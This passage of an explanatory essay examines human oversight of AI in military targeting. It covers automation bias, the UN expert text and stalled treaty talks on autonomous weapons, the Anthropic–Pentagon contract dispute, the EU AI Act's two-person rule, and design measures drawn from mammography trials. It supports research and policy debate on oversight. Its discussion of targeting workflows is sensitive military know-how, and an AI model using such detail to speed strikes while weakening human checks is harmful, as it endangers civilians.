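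This restriction suits automated recognition because a tank or missile launcher is military by nature, and its shape is good evidence of that. A farmhouse, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. Software can still mistake a tractor for a launcher, and a tank's shape does not show whether its crew is trying to surrender.

These proposals would require a person to decide whether to target an individual soldier. They would allow a weapon to select which tanks to attack on its own, within limits on place and time, even though the people inside might die.

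The ICRC also urged states to keep everything in the experts' draft, including the measures against automation bias. But the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover a system like Lavender, which, according to the officers, suggested people for others to attack.

### A promise to train people

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that they should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't require a person to approve each target.

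Training is a reasonable remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It is unclear whether training explains why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. A model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Training also does not reduce workload. An army could keep its promise to train operators by teaching them thoroughly about automation bias, yet still allow them 12.5 seconds for each target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that treating a human in the loop as protection creates "a false sense of security".

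### What the UN experts agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

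*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's analysis in EJIL: Talk!, examines the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the definition is based on capability, read literally it could include a Patriot battery even while its crew is using manual mode, since the battery can also fire automatically.

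According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, distinguished a particular formation that commanders have identified from a category of targets within which the system selects what to attack. Under the definition, a weapon that selects targets within a category counts as autonomous. The SPICE-250 bomb would therefore probably fall outside the definition when an operator assigns it one target, while Sari's hypothetical version, which searches an area for air-defence vehicles, would fall inside it. Directive 3000.09 similarly treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

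In den Bosch had also asked delegates whether a person must always exercise direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether earlier, indirect control can be enough, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts. The experts' text allows earlier control. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it:

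- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself;
- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists similar measures in the draft that states debated in the final week. That week, the phrase became "control and human judgment", but Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

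The December draft also asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that an earlier version said "detect, correct or mitigate". Losing "detect" may have weakened the provision, even though "prevent" sounds more ambitious. An army can detect automation bias only by measuring how often its operators approve wrong outputs, but it could claim to be preventing the bias by giving operators a lecture. The provision was still in the draft on the day before adoption, when Peru's delegate praised it, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

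A measure against automation bias has less scope in this text than it would in a rule on decision support, because an autonomous weapon may give its operator no individual recommendations to check. The bias can still affect a supervisor deciding whether to stop the weapon, or a commander who sets generous limits because the weapon has always worked before. But the text does not normally cover the analyst who approves yellow boxes in Maven.

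Sari thinks the definition could cover more than states intended, because it includes components "operating together" with a weapon. If Maven passed a target directly to a weapon that attacked it without human intervention, Maven might count as part of an autonomous weapon system. It probably wouldn't if an officer first decided whether to attack.

States also disagreed about the text despite the consensus. Turkey joined on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. Several other states regretted the deletion of a paragraph that, according to Chile, prohibited the manufacture of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Chile also complained that the text no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient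 basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Support in New York, deadlock in Geneva

In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows broad political support, but the General Assembly can't impose new weapons rules on states. Supporters hoped the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, would begin treaty negotiations.

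KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

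In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), a former international arms-control official says that Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's speaking rights and that the conference never formally adopted its agenda. Delegates had to work informally.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, gives the most detailed account of the last night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a weaker proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference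 to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States now have two more years to elaborate an instrument, but its content and legal force are undecided. The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" was a political defeat for treaty supporters. The consensus rule is the larger obstacle, because it would let Russia or any other party veto the result even under a mandate to negotiate.

Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto and allow stricter rules, but opponents wouldn't have to join. Russia, the United States and Israel have all stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

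### Why states disagree about a treaty

At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that a treaty would provide legal clarity and avoid many differing national interpretations that could undermine the law. Turkey's statement on the experts' text supports this concern, because Turkey accepts the paragraph on human control only as a description of existing rules, while Human Rights Watch sees it as a foundation for new ones. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not.

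At the same meeting, Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient, and KSL reports that the country wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. Israel has taken a similar position in the talks for years and has argued that autonomous weapons may sometimes comply with the law better than soldiers do.

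Autonomous weapons may well reduce civilian harm in some settings, which is a reason to permit those that have performed well in realistic tests, but not an argument against a treaty that requires those tests. The claim that existing law is sufficient is convincing for the duty to verify a target, which applies to all weapons. It is less convincing on how much a human must do, because the law doesn't specify this and states interpret it differently.

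But a treaty based on the experts' text would not address many of the known failures of human verification. The Minab strike, for example, would probably fall outside the definition because people selected the building in advance.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits through their contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the leading AI models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. Pentagon officials said that a private company should not decide how the military lawfully uses its tools.

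On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The war against Iran began the day after Trump's order. Claude reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented this if people approved the targets. The company had made much the same distinction as Directive 3000.09, between weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets to people.

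A contract can impose a limit much faster than a treaty can, but the customer can find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. OpenAI's published terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends partly on policies the Pentagon can change.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

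Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers many uses in areas such as policing, border control and employment. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

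Awareness is a modest requirement. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They also question whether lawmakers should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector can easily check that a screen shows a warning, but not whether the user is still thinking about it after 200 correct outputs.

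The rule is much more specific for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a station camera matches a passenger with a photograph on a watch list, two people must each check the match before anyone stops the passenger. A colleague who just countersigns the first person's decision has not verified the match separately. Whether a second reviewer catches many more errors depends on how independent the two checks are.

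EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so these waivers could remove much of the requirement's practical effect.

The requirement also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph. It would not apply to a gun detector like the one at Kenwood High School either, since such a system recognises objects and doesn't identify people.

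None of these duties applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would cover a police force that borrowed an army's face-recognition system for ordinary policing, but not the army's own use of the system on a battlefield. A European soldier who receives a face match from a drone must still do everything feasible to verify the target. That may sometimes require more than having two people look at a photograph, but no treaty sets a minimum number of reviewers or requires the soldier's commander to guard against automation bias.

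## Ways to make the human check work

Treaties don't specify how to design the screen, the shifts or the training, so the quality of a human check depends mostly on whoever designs them. Many measures could improve the check, but almost all the experimental evidence for them comes from hospitals and laboratories. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them in a working targeting cell.

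### Asking for the person's answer first

A reviewer who sees the machine's label before studying the image may adopt the label or look less carefully. Software can prevent this by hiding its label until the reviewer has recorded an answer. If the answer and the label differ, the reviewer looks again or a colleague decides.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to use an AI's advice to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, people using these three designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an army or hospital that lets users choose the design may lose the benefit.

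Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording the answer didn't make the task take longer.

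*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) proposes a milder version for targeting. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, would show analysts the recommendation but hide its confidence score until they record a judgement. This stops a high score from swaying them, but the label still can. A stronger design would draw an unlabelled box around the object, ask the analyst what it is and only then reveal the software's label, such as "military truck". Neither version helps with objects the software failed to detect.

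### Showing the evidence and its date

A label doesn't show how old or thin the evidence behind it is. The screen could show the original image beside the label, with the dates of the image and the intelligence record and the date someone last confirmed the record. This measure is aimed at what went wrong at Minab, but there seems to be no experiment on whether dates change what targeting staff approve. Displaying them may not be enough, since officials reportedly ignored warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike. A stricter system would block approval of any target with an old record until someone entered a newer source. In a neglected database, that could hold up a large share of the targets.

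Talbert points out that the layout can also make approval the default, for example when questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. He also worries about options the software never shows. In a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to footage of a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested he had left. This is one anecdote, but it is a good reason to give reviewers the raw footage and require the software to show alternative targets or interpretations.

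Explanations have made little difference on average, but they may work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze. By that reasoning, a heat map over a roof is of little use to a targeting officer. A note reading "military because of a 2013 record, no later source" would be more useful, because the officer can see in seconds how weak the evidence is.

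### Slowing reviewers down

A minimum review time, such as the 30-second wait tested in the meal experiment, prevents instant approvals, but reviewers can spend the wait looking at something else. A cap on cases per shift is harder to evade because it removes the reason to hurry. If 20 reviewers may each decide 40 cases in eight hours, they have 12 minutes for each case and can decide 800 a day, whereas the US Army's stated goal was 1,000 an hour.

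Some of the lost targets would be real. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the US missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of approval rules. A cap is easier to justify for buildings than for moving targets, and a crew defending itself against incoming missiles can't use one.

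Talbert would also require whoever authorises a strike to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria at that moment. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In a later version of the cockpit experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The rule would add a few seconds to each strike, but it would achieve little if tired officers pasted in the same sentence each time, a risk Talbert acknowledges.

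### Planting test items

When nearly every label is right, reviewers drift towards approving everything, and their commanders can't tell how many errors the reviewers would catch. Airports have the same problem with baggage, so their scanners insert artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted the weapons.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Several attempts to make volunteers more alert to rare targets failed. But after a series of brief practice sessions with many targets and full feedback, the volunteers searched better even when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

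A targeting cell could plant wrong labels in the same way. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. Commanders would need many planted items for a more precise estimate, and their staff would spend time on targets that don't exist. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes.

A worse risk in live operations is that somebody acts on a planted target. Armed police responded to a false alarm at Kenwood High School even after reviewers had cancelled it. Planting errors among past cases in a separate copy of the system would be safer, although reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

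### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake only if they judge independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of wrong labels. If their errors are independent, both miss 16 per cent. If the second sees the first one's approvals and accepts half of them without looking, the share missed by both rises to 28 per cent.

Breast screening provides the best evidence. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference may settle the doubtful cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that added AI as another independent reader. The radiologists could not see the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to the conference even if both radiologists had passed it. The three readers found 269 cancers, compared with 250 for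 the two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that one radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists.

An independent second reviewer of a target helps little if both people read the same outdated file. The second reviewer might be more useful working from different material, such as recent images and public maps, without seeing the original file. Talbert recommends that the person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. This separation is already usual in American practice for moving targets.

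Double review roughly doubles the labour. Even in medicine, a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. The EU's two-person rule for face matches will require the same extra labour.

### Training with the machine's mistakes

The evidence is stronger for practice with actual failures than for general lessons about AI, which don't reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

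For targeting, this suggests training analysts with wrong labels that their own software has produced in the terrain where they will use it. Trainers would have to collect new examples after every upgrade. They would also have to include plenty of correct labels, or analysts might learn to reject everything.

The Pentagon has been losing people who could provide related training. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had given 212 people from military commands and other agencies basic training in reducing civilian harm. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

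### Letting the software abstain

Most recognition software gives an answer even when the image is poor. It could instead abstain and pass the case to a person, which would leave reviewers more time for doubtful cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system called CoDoC that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to defer to a doctor. On British mammograms, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' work by 66 per cent. The researchers calculated these results from old scans, so no doctor used the system with patients.

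Abstention fails when the software is wrong but confident, as the US Air Force model was in 2021. The software's worst errors would then get the least scrutiny. In targeting, an abstention rule should therefore also depend on facts outside the model, such as whether the region is unfamiliar or the image is old, and a person should still check confident labels.

### Where to put scarce reviewers: the MASAI trial

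An army or hospital that can't assign two reviewers to every case has to choose which cases get two. MASAI, a large Swedish breast-screening trial, tested one way of choosing. The researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support.

In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90 per cent of scans had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, that means about 110 readings instead of 200, close to the 44 per cent reduction the trial measured.

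The main question was whether more cancers would slip through. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
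|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the first row as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The upper figure is just under the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, so the trial is strong evidence that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure and saved a great deal of work. The higher share of cancers caught at screening is less likely to be due to chance.

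The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating readers and how much from the marks on the scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI, when run on old scans, gave the top risk score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had caught but only 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most of the cancers that human readers had missed would therefore have gone to a single reader, though some may not have been visible to anyone.

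A targeting cell could divide its work in a similar way. If a review takes 30 minutes, having two people review each of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, while having a second person review only 100 of them would take 550. Choosing those 100 is difficult. The purpose of MASAI's rule is to put attention where a mistake would do most harm, which for a strike means targets near homes or schools and targets with old records or conflicting sources. Sending the software's most confident detections to two people, as MASAI's rule does, would not serve that purpose here.

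A match between an old record and an old picture can look like an easy case, as Minab presumably did. A sensible precaution is to send a random sample of the easy cases to a second reviewer as well, which would show whether the sorting rule was missing errors. A 5 per cent sample would be 45 targets and take less than 23 extra hours.

### Why war is harder to learn from

The MASAI researchers could count their failures because they could follow the women for two years. A missed cancer is usually diagnosed eventually, and when radiologists recall a woman needlessly, further tests show that the scan was a false alarm. The researchers also had a comparison group, and tumours don't change their appearance to evade detection by the software.

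After an air strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site. Aerial images can show that a missile destroyed a building but not who was inside. If the reviewer rejected the target, nobody may ever find out whether it was real. The attacker may not want to know, either. Staff can therefore approve wrong targets for years while believing that the targeting process works.

Some of this is a choice. Turse reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, and that officials say its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Those records would have been the military's closest equivalent to MASAI's follow-up. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme intact. By August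 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes that Congress require three steps after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would suspend the AI system in comparable missions, an independent body would review the data and approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. The Red Cross has likewise recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but Hudson notes that the bill includes no automatic pause.

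Suspending the software would help only if the strikes also slowed down. If Central Command had switched off Maven after Minab but kept attacking at the same rate from the same database, the errors in the database would have remained and staff would have had fewer ways to find them.

### Machines that check people

Central Command instead added more machine review. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting of September 2026, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

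In 2025 Palantir engineers showed Air & Space Forces Magazine the Collateral Concern Check Framework, a tool that searches data sets for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a proposed target. It always searches the military's no-strike list. The commander chooses the other data sets, the distance and how many times the check runs. The no-strike list can be out of date, so if the commander adds no other data sets, the check could miss a building that public maps label as a school. It is unclear whether anyone ran such a check on the Minab site.

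The case for machine review is good because software can compare every planned target with recent images and public maps, including targets that nobody suspects are wrong. Before Minab, reviewers usually asked for an automated image comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves. The Decoder reports that targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times also hoped automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for people to review.

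Software that raises an alert only after a radiologist has given an opinion can correct that opinion without having shaped it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered more than 460,000 women in Germany. In the study, software raised an alert when a radiologist had called a scan normal but the software found it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted roughly a quarter of the approximately 4,000 alerts, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

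Maven can't correct the military's official intelligence databases, and better algorithms won't change that. If one of the platform's new checks alerts an analyst, who then rejects the target, the false entry will still be there for the next headquarters. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence will cause deadly errors.

### Relying on the new check too

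Staff may also check less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to catch such errors before Minab. Maven now has functions for flagging stale intelligence, so staff will be more reassured when no warning appears, and a failure to warn will do more harm.

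Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how good the machine is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and people catch 12 of them, so that eight get through. In this invented example, people then either keep up their effort or relax and catch only four:

| | People still catch 12 | People catch only 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine check | 8 get through | 16 get through |
| Machine catches 30% of the rest | about 6 | about 11 |
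| Machine catches 70% of the rest | about 2 | about 5 |

If staff check less carefully because a machine also checks, a weak machine check leaves more errors than careful staff would alone, while a strong one leaves fewer. But the machine might catch almost no errors about a building that changed after the newest data in every source it searches was collected.

Turse reports that the civilian-protection centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments while losing most of its staff. Before the cuts, according to Human Rights Watch, American forces had used multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. Software may find a school's web page faster than such a team, but if it replaces the team, somebody still has to follow up the alert and have the authority to hold the strike.

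Several measures for checking machines also work here. Analysts can finish their own review before they see the machine's alerts, as the German radiologists did. The screen can list which sources the software searched and how recent they were, instead of showing "no anomalies found". The command can also plant outdated records in a test copy of the database and count how many the analysts and the software each catch. If the analysts' share falls after the software arrives, the command will know that they have started relying on it.
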